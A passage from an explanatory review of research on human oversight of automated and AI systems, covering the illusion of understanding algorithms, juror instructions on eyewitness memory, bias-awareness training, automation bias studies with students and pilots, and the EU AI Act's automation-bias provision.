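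In another experiment, also with 400 people, the researchers tried to interrupt the projection. Some participants wrote about fundamental differences between themselves and a radiologist, or an algorithm, before rating how well they understood the radiologist's or algorithm's diagnosis of a joint disease. For the radiologist, this exercise reduced the drop in ratings after explaining from 1.06 points to 0.36, but it had no reliable effect for the algorithm. Bonezzi and colleagues accept that projection is only part of the cause, since some of the illusion remained.

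Telling people that a judgment is difficult made them less sure that they understood their own thinking. This is the closest these experiments come to a lesson about self-knowledge, but it differs from the lesson about confabulation. Participants read only that ordinary people are bad at predicting who will reoffend. Someone can predict badly and still know how they arrived at the prediction.

### Willingness to use medical AI

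Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, examined whether the illusion affects people's willingness to use AI. Their five main experiments had 2,699 participants. In the first, people rated their understanding of how a doctor or an algorithm checks skin scans for cancer, explained the process, and rated their understanding again. Average ratings fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor and from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm, according to a poster by Cadario (2020).

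Two later experiments tried to make people feel they understood more by showing some of them a diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm reaches a diagnosis. One diagram showed the algorithm comparing a photograph of a mole with libraries of harmless and cancerous moles. According to the poster, the diagrams raised the average rating for understanding the algorithm from 4.20 to 5.71 in one experiment and from 4.50 to 5.92 in the other. Willingness to use the algorithm also rose. In one experiment, it rose to about the same level as willingness to use the doctor (5.31 and 5.32). In the other, it rose from 4.66 to 5.49 but stayed below the doctor's 6.07. The diagrams didn't make people less willing to use the doctor.

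The researchers also ran two Google ads for a skin cancer app. One described the algorithm as checking whether moles are cancerous, and the other as checking how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and color. The ads appeared 14,013 times. People clicked on the more detailed one 6.36% of the time, compared with 3.29% for the other. The extra detail doesn't show how often the algorithm is right.

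Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing an explanation is available can make people feel that they understand an algorithm. They attribute this effect to a sense of empowerment and found that it can lead people to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A legal right to an explanation, like the one Loomis wanted, might therefore increase people's trust in algorithms even if they never used it. A button that offers to show an AI system's reasoning might do the same.

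Explaining an algorithm doesn't always make people more willing to use it, though. In *How Algorithm Complexity Drives the Effects on Use of Advice*, Haubitz and colleagues gave two groups the same advice from a fairly simple algorithm and told one group how it worked. That group followed the advice less often, although participants had said they would appreciate transparency. Perhaps a simple method is less impressive once people know how it works. Promising an explanation doesn't always help either. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), patients were no more likely to choose an AI diagnosis when their doctor stressed that they would explain the AI's advice and consider it when deciding on treatment.

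### Beliefs about other people's self-knowledge

Thinking that you understand a judge is different from thinking that the judge understands herself. People do seem to believe that others know their own habits well. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl (2008) asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, about 25 everyday activities, such as arguing and watching television. The residents rated how accurately people can predict how much they do each activity, and how accurately they can predict this for others they know well. For every activity except laughing, the residents thought people were clearly better at predicting their own behavior. The average gap was about one standard deviation.

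Vazire and Mehl then tested this belief with 79 students, who wore a small recorder for four days. It switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and the students couldn't tell when. For 20 of the activities, the researchers compared the recordings with the students' ratings of themselves and with ratings by their friends and relatives. Both sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.26 with the recordings, so the friends and relatives were as accurate as the students, and neither group was very accurate.

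Those ratings concern how often people do things, but beliefs about why they do them may differ. In *You don't know me, but I know you* (2001), Pronin and colleagues found that college roommates believed they knew themselves better than their peers knew themselves. In *Explaining the Illusion of Asymmetric Insight*, Steglich-Petersen and Skipper note that the roommates' belief was stronger for private matters, including motives, than for qualities anyone can observe.

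People may therefore readily accept that their colleagues confabulate but make an exception for themselves, as Nisbett and Wilson's participants did when they heard the theory about the pill. If people think they understand a judge because they think they understand their own minds, a lesson about confabulation that doesn't weaken their confidence in their self-knowledge may not dispel the illusion that they understand the judge.

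### Less trust in people, more acceptance of AI

An overseer who stops assuming that a radiologist's thinking is easy to follow has one less reason to prefer the radiologist to an AI system, but has learned nothing about which of the system's answers are wrong. One physician in *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2025) reasoned similarly, saying that much of what doctors believe they do correctly may be flawed and asking why they shouldn't accept support from AI.

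An overseer who accepts more AI advice, whether or not it is right, has lowered their threshold for accepting it. The experiments on the illusion can't show whether the overseer's sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, also changes, because participants never had to judge whether a particular answer was right.

Even the claim that doubting people leads to accepting AI has only indirect support. The *Supplemental Materials* include a further experiment in which 300 people imagined that a recruiter or an algorithm had rejected them after a video interview. Trust in the decision averaged 4.05 out of 7 for the recruiter and 2.88 for the algorithm. A third group wrote about how they differed from a recruiter before rating the recruiter's decision. They reported less understanding of the recruiter than the first group (4.58 against 5.61), and their trust averaged 3.63.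 The exercise narrowed the gap in trust between recruiter and algorithm by about a third, entirely by lowering trust in the recruiter. Nobody rated the algorithm after the exercise, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who lose faith in recruiters trust algorithms any more than before. In the experiments by Cadario and colleagues, people became more willing to use AI because they felt they understood it better, not because they realized they understood doctors less well than they had thought.

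People have other reasons to prefer human experts. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, suggests that people trust judges partly because it takes years of competition to become one. She thinks a good track record would similarly reassure people about an algorithm, and that evidence of accuracy would persuade a skeptical public more than pointing out that humans are inscrutable too. Some of this preference may be hard to change even with such evidence. When Gong and colleagues offered 200 hospital patients a choice between a pharmacist and a robot to prepare their infusion, 187 chose the pharmacist, although the researchers had told them that the two performed about equally well.

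Projection can also make people trust humans less. Bonezzi and colleagues point out that someone inclined to favor applicants of their own gender or ethnic background may expect a recruiter to do the same, and so prefer an algorithm. Such a person would trust the recruiter more if they projected less. In the hiring experiment, trust instead fell as people projected less, but the participants read nothing about discrimination. Whether projection raises or lowers trust probably depends on what people think of their own judgment. A course on confabulation would tend to lower their opinion of it. If they projected this lower opinion onto recruiters and doctors, they would trust them less, and AI might again look better by comparison.

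The doubt might also spread to AI. In one experiment by Meyers and colleagues, people who had tried to explain one thing claimed to know less about unrelated topics too, such as how snow forms or how trade with China affects Americans. An overseer who has just failed to explain how a radiologist reads a scan might also feel less sure that they understand the AI system, and become more skeptical of both.

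## Jurors who were taught how memory fails

Jurors have to decide whether a particular account is right, which the people in the experiments on the illusion of understanding did not have to do. Some courts have taught jurors psychology to help them. An eyewitness who picks the wrong man out of a lineup is often sincere and confident, much like someone who gives a false reason for their own choice. Jurors who learn why such witnesses make mistakes, and then judge one, are the closest well-studied parallel to overseers who learn about confabulation and then judge an AI system's explanation. The parallel isn't exact, because a witness reports what they saw and not why they did something.

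Jurors need to be taught how memory fails. By May 2025, a US registry had linked mistaken identifications to 995 of the 3,676 exonerations it had recorded since 1989, according to *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* (Helm and Chen, 2025). *Evaluating witness testimony* (Helm, 2021) cites a telephone survey in which 63% of Americans surveyed agreed that memory works like a video camera, while none of the 73 experts in the same research did.

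### The New Jersey instruction

In *State v. Henderson* (2011), the New Jersey Supreme Court changed its own test for admitting identification evidence and required judges to give juries fuller warnings about it. The court did so because the older federal standard ignored most of what affects the accuracy of such evidence (Trenary, 2013). The warnings cover features of the crime, such as the lighting, and the way police run a lineup, which the legal system can control.

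Under the instruction that followed in 2012, the judge tells jurors that memory is not like a video recording and can go wrong when a person perceives, retains or retrieves an event. The judge then covers about fifteen factors. Stress, a brief glimpse, a visible weapon or a disguise can make an identification less reliable. A lineup should have at least six people or photos, and the officer in charge should not know which one is the suspect. Police who tell a witness that she picked the right man may make her more confident and change how well she remembers seeing him. The judge adds that no factor or combination of factors shows that a particular witness is wrong, and leaves the jurors to weigh them.

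### Fewer convictions, but no better judgment

In *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (2015), Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson tested the instruction on 335 adults recruited online. Each watched a roughly 35-minute video of a robbery and murder trial that hinged on one eyewitness. In the version with a strong identification, the police showed her eight photographs and the officer didn't know who the suspect was. In the weak version, she saw only five photographs, and the officer knew who the suspect was, asked leading questions and confirmed her choice. The two versions differed in ten such ways. At the end, the judge read out either the New Jersey instruction or a short standard one based on Florida's, which has jurors consider little more than whether the witness seemed honest, had a chance to see and had an accurate memory.

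Under the standard instruction, 23% of jurors convicted on the weak identification and 26% on the strong one. Under the New Jersey instruction, 9% (about 7 of 80) convicted on the weak identification and 12% (about 10 of 83) on the strong one. If a guilty verdict counts as accepting the identification, d′, which measures how well jurors distinguished strong identifications from weak ones, was about 0.10 with the standard instruction and 0.17 with the new one, a negligible difference. The jurors weren't aware of any difficulty, since on average they rated their understanding of the instruction above 5.5 out of 6.

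An older warning, the Telfaire instruction, did more harm. American courts have used it since the 1970s. Papailiou and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment by Greene in which it cut convictions on strong identifications from 41% to 7%, while convictions on weak ones stayed at about 3%. Those figures imply that d′ fell from about 1.7 to 0.4. Jurors already doubted the weak identifications, so almost all the doubt the instruction added was about the strong ones.

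Other tests of the New Jersey instruction found no drop in convictions. When Dillon, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Henderson Instructions*, showed a simulated trial to 468 adults eligible for jury service, the instruction made them more skeptical of the identification but didn't change their verdicts. Jones, Bergold and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony*, assigned 452 mock jurors to 20 versions of a videotaped trial. No version of the instruction changed their verdicts, but an expert witness made them less likely to convict whether the evidence was good or bad. Even without help, these jurors convicted more often when the police had run the identification well. Neither the instruction nor the expert led them to consider how well the eyewitness could have seen the culprit.

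Real jurors discuss the case before they decide, which might help them apply the judge's instruction. In *Eyewitnesses in the courtroom*, Bergold, Jones and colleagues (2021) had 79 mock juries of five to nine people watch a reenacted trial and deliberate. The instruction did not affect the verdicts of the juries or of individual jurors.

One lawyer told Greenfieldboyce (2016) that jurors should be skeptical of eyewitnesses, given how many people DNA tests have cleared. Papailiou and colleagues also note that the New Jersey instruction may be an improvement for anyone who accepts the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

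Suppose 100 guilty defendants face strong identifications and 100 innocent ones face weak identifications. At the rates in this experiment, the new instruction would save 14 innocent people from conviction and let 14 guilty people go. By Blackstone's ratio, that is an excellent trade. But acquitting all 200 defendants would be even better, because it would save the remaining 9 innocent people and free only 12 more guilty ones. So an instruction can be worth having in a criminal court even if it doesn't help jurors use the identification at all. An overseer who applied the same logic would reject everything the AI system produced.

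### Expert witnesses

Expert testimony has been studied for longer than the New Jersey instruction, and it has mostly the same problem. Wise, Sartori and colleagues (2014), in *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*, report a summary of 12 studies from before 1995. An expert made jurors more skeptical in 10 of them. Eight of the 12 could also show whether jurors became more sensitive, and jurors did so in only two. Seven later studies gave little reason to change that conclusion.

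Brian Cutler, Steven Penrod and Hedy Dexter reported one of the better results in 1989, from mock jurors who watched a realistic videotaped trial. Jurors who heard an expert gave more weight to the conditions in which the witness had seen and identified the culprit, and less to her confidence, than jurors who heard no expert. They were no more skeptical overall. So an expert can improve jurors' judgment, though not reliably.

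People can learn a fact about memory without using it. Wise and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants seemed to understand what an expert said about witnesses' confidence but left it out of their judgments. In another study, people's answers to survey questions about eyewitness memory didn't predict how they assessed witnesses.

Test scores can also overstate what people know. In a survey by Wise and others, American defense attorneys got 78% of questions about eyewitnesses right and prosecutors got 47%. Wise and colleagues think the defense attorneys did better partly because they were more suspicious of eyewitnesses, not because they knew more. Suspicious people could likewise do well on a quiz about confabulation if most of the correct answers were that people's explanations are unreliable.

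### Slides and worked examples

The clearest success was a lesson of 24 slides that Nell Pawlenko and colleagues tested on 293 psychology students. *The Interview-Identification-Eyewitness Factor (I-I-Eye) Method for Analyzing Eyewitness Testimony* (The Jury Expert, 2013) describes the test. The lesson was based on I-I-Eye, a method for assessing eyewitnesses developed by Richard Wise, a psychologist and lawyer. It taught students to look first at how the police interviewed the witness, then at how they ran the identification, and only then at conditions at the crime scene. It also gave examples of good and bad practice, such as open and leading questions. One control group saw slides about a juror's general duties, and another saw slides about five factors that the US Supreme Court has told jurors to consider, including the witness's attention and confidence.

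All the students then read a 27-page transcript of a murder trial. The crime scene was the same in every copy, but the police followed proper procedure on 11 points in the version with the strong identification and broke it on all 11 in the weak one. Students who had seen the I-I-Eye slides convicted 55% of the time on the strong version and 16% on the weak one (a d′ of about 1.1). Neither control group could tell the two versions apart. Averaged over both versions, the I-I-Eye group convicted slightly more often than the others, so the slides had not simply made them skeptical. The I-I-Eye group was also much more likely to cite the police's conduct as a reason for their verdict, while the control groups tended to complain that there was no forensic evidence.

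Helm tested something closer to a lecture in an experiment where 411 British adults read a summary of a murder case. In the version with weak evidence, one witness named the defendant only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other did so only after hearing his name from the first witness. Eight memory experts had read this version, and none would have convicted. Before reading the case, some participants got a basic warning that an honest, convincing witness may be wrong. Others got what Helm calls a training direction, which described experiments on false memory and explained how people can mistake a familiar face for the one they saw at the scene.

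The training direction reduced the conviction rate in the weak case from 41.2% to 23.5% and left it almost unchanged in the strong case. Greater sensitivity would produce this pattern, but the difference in the training's effect between the two cases was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). The basic warning had no significant effect on verdicts.

| Experiment and lesson | Guilty, weak identification | Guilty, strong identification | d′ |
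|---|---|---|---|
| Papailiou and colleagues: standard instruction | 23% | 26% | 0.10 |
| New Jersey instruction | 9% | 12% | 0.17 |
| Pawlenko and colleagues: slides on a juror's duties | 30% | 30% | 0.00 |
| Slides on the Supreme Court's five factors | 36% | 27% | −0.25 |
| I-I-Eye slides | 16% | 55% | 1.12 |
| Helm: no direction | 41.2% | 72.1% | 0.81 |
| Training direction | 23.5% | 73.3% | 1.34 |

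Only comparisons within an experiment mean much here, because the cases differed.

Later tests of the slides were encouraging but less dramatic. *Educating jurors about eyewitness testimony in criminal cases* (2016) reports two experiments in which the slides again increased sensitivity, even in cases that also had circumstantial and forensic evidence. *Improving the evaluation of eyewitness evidence in legal decision-making* (Saraiva, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2022) reports two more, with 324 and 322 people. The slides helped people recognize strong cases but did little to help them recognize weak ones, where a mistake can send an innocent person to prison. Adding an active component to the lesson made no further difference, which counts against the idea that practice explains why the French chatbot workshop was more successful than the Estonian text.

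### Why some lessons worked

The successful lessons may have worked because they gave jurors specific things to check, while the failed ones gave general warnings. Helm's results fit this explanation, since her basic warning included nothing specific to check.

The New Jersey instruction is harder to explain this way, because it gave jurors things to check. The judge told them that a lineup should have at least six photographs, and the weak lineup had five. Papailiou and colleagues wondered whether vague terms were to blame, since the judge never said how much stress counts as "high". They concluded that vagueness could be only part of the answer, because their two versions differed on clear-cut points.

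How jurors had to use the cues probably mattered more. The New Jersey judge listed about fifteen factors and left jurors to weigh them. The slides put the factors in order and stressed police procedure. Wise's full method also gives jurors a default. If the police seriously biased the interview or the lineup, jurors assume the testimony is inaccurate unless the witness had an unusually good view or other evidence strongly supports the testimony.

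*Sensitizing Jurors to Factors Influencing the Accuracy* (Jones, 2015) came close to testing this. Jones rewrote the New Jersey instruction to be more like the slides, making it shorter and adding prompts about how each factor affects accuracy. Jurors who heard the new version were more sensitive than those who heard the original to how well the witness could have seen the culprit. The new version was also less tailored to the facts of the case, so a lesson doesn't have to be about a particular case as long as jurors can apply it to that case.

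Limiting the lesson to a single cue may also help. *Keep it simple* focused on when the witness expressed confidence, because confidence at the lineup is more informative than confidence in court months later. A simple directive from an expert did more to help potential jurors use this distinction than part of the New Jersey instruction did.

Other differences between the experiments could also explain their results. The New Jersey instruction took about 15 minutes to read, compared with 5 for the standard one. Jurors may have taken its length, or the judge's decision to read it at all, as a hint that this witness was unreliable. Papailiou and colleagues point to earlier work in which an expert hired by one side made jurors more sensitive, while an expert working for neither side made them only more skeptical. Perhaps people think harder about advice from a source they don't fully trust.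 If so, the I-I-Eye slides might only make jurors more skeptical when a judge presents them. Timing could also matter, since Pawlenko's students and Helm's participants had their lessons before the evidence. Helm argues that advice at the end of a trial comes too late because jurors have already built a story of what happened.

The test also favored the slides, because they stressed police procedure and the two transcripts differed only in procedure, on 11 points at once. Jones, Bergold and Penrod varied eight factors one at a time and found that instructions made no difference. Instructions helped only when the researchers combined several factors to make an identification extremely good or extremely poor.

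### Witnesses who were known to be right or wrong

In all of these mock trials, an identification counted as strong if it was made under good conditions, and nobody could say whether the witness was right. A higher d′ therefore shows that jurors applied the lesson. Applying it made their verdicts more accurate only if the lesson was true.

Helm and Chen avoided this problem by using real identifications. Their witnesses had watched a video of someone stealing a laptop and then tried to pick the thief out of a lineup. Another 487 people each watched four of these witnesses, two right and two wrong, and judged whether each had picked the right person. They believed 78% of the correct identifications and 37% of the false ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1.

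Some participants read a warning that convincing witnesses may be wrong. Others read how often witnesses are right on average when their confidence is low (65%), moderate (75%) or high (95%). Neither text made people significantly more accurate, even though they read it before the evidence. *The effectiveness of judicial instructions on eyewitness evidence* (2020) also found that the instructions used in Victoria, Australia, didn't help people tell accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones.

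Another problem with the New Jersey instruction is that it tells jurors confidence is generally an unreliable sign of accuracy. Helm and Chen cite a more recent analysis of 15 studies in which witnesses who were at least 90% confident were right more than 95% of the time under fair conditions. In their own set of 40 identifications, average confidence was about 80% for the correct ones and 55% for the false ones. The warning still makes sense when police feedback has inflated a witness's confidence, but jurors who applied it to every witness would discard one of their better clues. A course on confabulation could do similar harm if it taught overseers to ignore every sign of confidence.

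Correct beliefs about memory didn't help these participants much either. Helm and Chen asked about 30 beliefs, and only three were associated with better judgment, when one or two would be expected by chance. Participants who judged well tended to cite witnesses' statements about how difficult the choice was or how well they remember strangers. Those who judged badly paid more attention to how much detail a witness gave and to signs such as hesitation. AI explanations are usually detailed, so an overseer with the same habit would probably believe too many of them.

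### How far jurors resemble overseers

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison, and most of them decide alone after less than an hour. The lawyer who spoke to Greenfieldboyce thought it impossible to know how the New Jersey instruction had affected real trials, which usually include other evidence.

Each mock juror also gave only one verdict, so the d′ figures compare groups and can't show whether any one person became better at telling cases apart. Unlike a juror, an overseer may judge hundreds of answers and have a chance to learn from finding out later that some were wrong.

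A verdict is also an imperfect measure of how much a juror believes a witness. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a juror can think an identification is probably right and still acquit. In the experiment by Papailiou and colleagues, about three quarters of jurors acquitted even with the strong identification and the standard instruction. That left little room for a lesson to show a benefit in the weak case, and it may have hidden differences in how much jurors believed the witness. Acquittal is the default in a criminal trial, but an overseer has no general reason to make rejection the default. A pharmacist who wrongly rejects an AI system's answer may deprive a patient of a useful medicine.

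The slides worked by directing jurors to evidence from outside the testimony, such as whether the officer running the lineup knew who the suspect was. An overseer who has only the text of an AI's explanation can't make that kind of check. They would need to know how the explanation was produced, for example whether the user's question had suggested the answer. Even with that information, teaching people to spot errors may be harder than preventing them. Wise and colleagues argue that eyewitness errors are much easier to prevent than to detect afterward. Garrett (2020), in *Judging Eyewitness Evidence*, would rather ban courtroom identifications and have witnesses describe only what they saw at the scene and at the lineup.

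## Students and pilots who were taught about their own biases

The lessons for jurors were about other people's mistakes. Overseers can also make mistakes themselves, for instance by favoring whatever the AI system has suggested. Psychologists have taught students and pilots about their own biases of this kind. Such lessons can change what people say about their own bias and, less reliably, what they decide. When people work with automated systems, the lessons have reduced some kinds of error but not others.

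### The bias blind spot

People tend to notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006) reviews studies in which people read short descriptions of several biases and rated how prone they were to each. Students thought they were less prone than the average American and than others in their seminar. Travelers at an airport thought they were less prone than the other people there that day. Doctors recognize that gifts from drug companies influence other doctors but think they resist the effect themselves. In a later sample of more than 600 Americans, over 85% considered themselves less biased than average, and only one person claimed to be more biased.

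Vanity explains part of this. Emily Pronin, a Princeton psychologist who coined the term with two colleagues, thinks another part comes from how people look for bias. They judge whether a colleague is biased by what the colleague does, but they judge themselves by searching their own thoughts for a biased motive. Most biases leave no trace in those thoughts, so people find nothing and conclude that they were fair. Pronin calls this misplaced faith in looking inward the introspection illusion. A pharmacist who wonders whether she accepted an answer only because the AI system gave it will probably remember only pharmacological reasons.

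Searching harder for one's own biases may not help. Pronin's chapter in *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (Zanna, 2009) cites an experiment by Uhlmann and Cohen on hiring a police chief, in which the participants most confident of their own objectivity were especially likely to discriminate against women.

People also assume they see the world as it is, so they suspect bias in anyone who disagrees with them. If overseers treat AI systems the same way, a lesson about bias could give them another reason to dismiss answers they already dislike.

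### A lesson about introspection

Telling people about a bias doesn't usually persuade them that they have it. In one early study, researchers told participants that people tend to rate themselves too favorably, and invited them to admit they might have done so too. According to Pronin, participants still claimed their ratings were objective.

Pronin and Matthew Kugler tried a different lesson in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007). They gave participants what looked like an article from the journal *Science*. It described how processes outside awareness affect judgment and action, and warned against relying on introspection to detect them. Those who read it did not rate themselves as less biased than other people, while a control group did.

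The article's message is close to what an overseer would learn in a course on confabulation, and its readers evidently applied it to themselves. Nisbett and Wilson's participants, by contrast, accepted the theory about the fake pill only for other people. But Pronin and Kugler measured only what people said about their bias, and participants who had just read that introspection is unreliable could easily guess which answer the researchers expected. Even someone who sincerely admits to being as biased as other people still doesn't know which of their judgments are biased, or by how much.

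Pronin listed as an open question whether people who learn that introspection is fallible go on to correct their biases. An experiment by Son Hing and colleagues gave her some reason for hope. People with strong unconscious prejudice became aware of it and then behaved with even less prejudice than people who had little to begin with. But they had learned about one particular bias of their own, which is more specific than the lesson that introspection is fallible.

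Pronin told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the best defense against bias is to limit one's exposure to information that could cause it, as orchestras do when they audition musicians behind a screen. This advice doesn't depend on self-knowledge. An overseer's equivalent might be to write down an answer before looking at the AI system's.

### Training that changed decisions

Early attempts to train people out of their biases had little success, as Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) note in *Debiasing Decisions*. Their own training, a computer game for some participants and a video for others, worked better. Morewedge (2019) reports 1,076 laboratory participants in *Evidence That Training Can Improve Decision Making*. Each had a single session of 30 to 90 minutes on three of six biases, which included the bias blind spot and confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already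 believes.

*Debiasing Decisions* reports that the games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately afterward and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% at both points. People also improved on types of problem that the training hadn't covered.

Sellier and colleagues (2019) list four ingredients in the games: a warning about the bias, an explanation of which way it pushes people, feedback on their own answers, and extensive coaching. They attribute the large effects to practice and personal feedback, which would explain why the games beat the videos. But in the later tests of the eyewitness slides, adding an active component made no difference. Perhaps practice helps more when people see their own mistakes than when they rehearse spotting someone else's.

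Tests given by the trainers themselves may make the training look more effective than it is, so Sellier and colleagues looked for an effect on a decision that students didn't know was a test. They gave 290 graduate students in three professional programs a game about confirmation bias. The students' timetables determined whether they played it before or after solving a business case in one of their courses. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* describes the case, in which a racing team must decide whether to enter a race. The story and the prize money tempt readers to enter, but the data show that the engine is almost certain to fail. The case is well known in management training and is modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

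Trained students were 29% less likely to choose to race, according to the summary in *Training to reduce cognitive biases* (Bownds, 2019). They also wrote fewer arguments in favor of racing, which suggests they had weighed the evidence differently. This is better evidence than a questionnaire about one's own bias, although assigning students by timetable is a weaker safeguard than assigning them at random.

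Training might also make people overcorrect. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* argues that it did not do so here, because trained students chose the better solution more often. But the only right answer in this case was to withdraw, so students would also have done better if the game had just made them more cautious. To rule that out, researchers would need a second case, with an equally tempting story, in which the engine was sound and the team should race. The article also acknowledges that this was a single field experiment that other researchers need to repeat.

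People with the largest blind spots about their own biases seem to learn least from training, according to Carnegie Mellon University's report on research led by Irene Scopelliti. The research also found that these people pay less attention to advice. An optional course on bias for overseers might therefore attract mainly those who need it less.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automated systems can mislead their operators in two ways. *Automation*, Linda Skitka's report for NASA, defines a commission error as following an automated instruction without checking it, or despite other evidence against it. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the system didn't flag it. A pharmacist makes a commission error if she gives a dose that an AI system wrongly recommended, and an omission error if she misses a drug interaction that the system should have flagged.

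Skitka first measured how common these errors are. Eighty students did a simplified flying task, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to mention six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. On average, students thought the aid's instructions were correct about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%. So a general belief that the system is fallible, which is roughly what a warning provides, did not stop people from obeying it. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments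 tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events (88.7 of 100) than students without it (83.7), so teaching them to ignore it would have made them less accurate.

### Teaching students about automation bias

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a follow-up in 2000 that tested whether training could help. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs and received one of three kinds of instruction. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and a second group that they must check it. The third group also had to check it, but the researchers first explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, described both kinds of error and said how to prevent them.

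| Instruction | Average commission errors, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Can check the aid | 3.84 |
| Must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Must check, with a lesson on automation bias | 2.59 |

The lesson reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instruction, and the group that had it also did reliably better than the group that was only told to check. This is fairly direct evidence that learning about a human tendency can help more than an instruction alone. Working in pairs made no difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages.

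Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. The reason may be that a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while catching an omission requires them to keep watching when nothing has happened. A lesson they remember only when the aid gives an instruction won't make them do that. Overseers of AI systems may have the same difficulty with an explanation that leaves out the real cause of an answer, since everything it mentions may be true.

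The number of commission errors also can't show whether the students became better at telling when the aid was wrong or only more skeptical of it. In the first experiment, students responded correctly to about 94% of the 88 events that the aid handled properly. By a rough calculation, if that rate stayed the same after the lesson, their sensitivity (d′) would have risen from about 1.2 to 1.8. If the lesson had only made them more skeptical, the rate would instead have fallen to about 85%, which would mean about eight more missed responses in exchange for 1.25 fewer commission errors.

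The task also made checking unusually easy, because the gauges were on the same screen and never wrong. The pharmacist can look up a drug interaction, but she has no comparable way to check whether the system's explanation reflects how it reached its answer.

### The same lesson for pilots

Kathleen Mosier, who worked with Skitka, ran a companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center with professional pilots, who might avoid errors that students make in a flying game. The pilots flew a simulator in crews of two. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem for them too. In 2001, Mosier and colleagues reported that neither training about automation bias nor prompts to verify had any detectable effect on the pilots.

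The two results are hard to reconcile. Pilots have years of habits that a short lesson may not change, whereas the students had learned the task minutes earlier. The pilot study could also have had too few crews to detect a modest benefit. But the pilot result deserves more weight in decisions about training experienced overseers, because pilots resemble them more closely than the students do.

### Warnings and real failures

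Operators may not take the possibility of failure seriously until they see a system fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students had already spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand.

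The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. In the later test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before missing one. It later missed another and finally gave a wrong diagnosis. The results cover 23 students.

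| Failure during the test | Warned only | Warned and had seen the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

(The last row gives the figure for everyone, since the two groups hardly differed.)

Most of the students who had only been told that the aid could miss a fault overlooked the first one it missed, as the first row shows, so the warning did little by itself. By the second missed fault they did about as well as the other group, apparently because they had now experienced a failure themselves. The percentages are imprecise with so few students, but the gap in the first row is too large to be due to chance.

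Seeing the aid fail made students more careful only about that kind of failure. Those who had seen it miss faults looked at more information while it was silent, about 19 readings a minute compared with 14, but did not check its diagnoses more thoroughly. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more carefully but paid no more attention when the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of each of the aid's functions. An overseer who has caught a chatbot inventing a reference may likewise start checking references without becoming more alert to what its explanations leave out.

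This narrow effect is an advantage because one kind of failure didn't make the students distrust the whole system. They therefore weren't simply becoming more skeptical.

Checking the readings did not guarantee that students would catch the aid's wrong diagnosis either. On earlier faults, students who caught it had looked at 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who missed it. But about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had first looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong, so telling them to check more would not have helped.

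Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who had worked on both of these experiments, concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The evidence fits this conclusion if "prevent" means stop entirely, since students still followed more than two wrong instructions out of six after Skitka's lesson. But training can still help. Skitka's lesson reduced commission errors and experience of missed alarms reduced omissions, though neither reduced both.

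### The duty to stay aware of automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education or criminal proceedings. It requires the companies that develop these systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on the output. When adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these rules, in most cases until as late as December 2027.

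Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they believe it is the first to appear in any EU law. They worry that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to notify people, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual. The students in the "warned only" group had received about that much. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading, in which providers would have to take measures that make the bias less likely, because the same article of the Act says that oversight must be effective.

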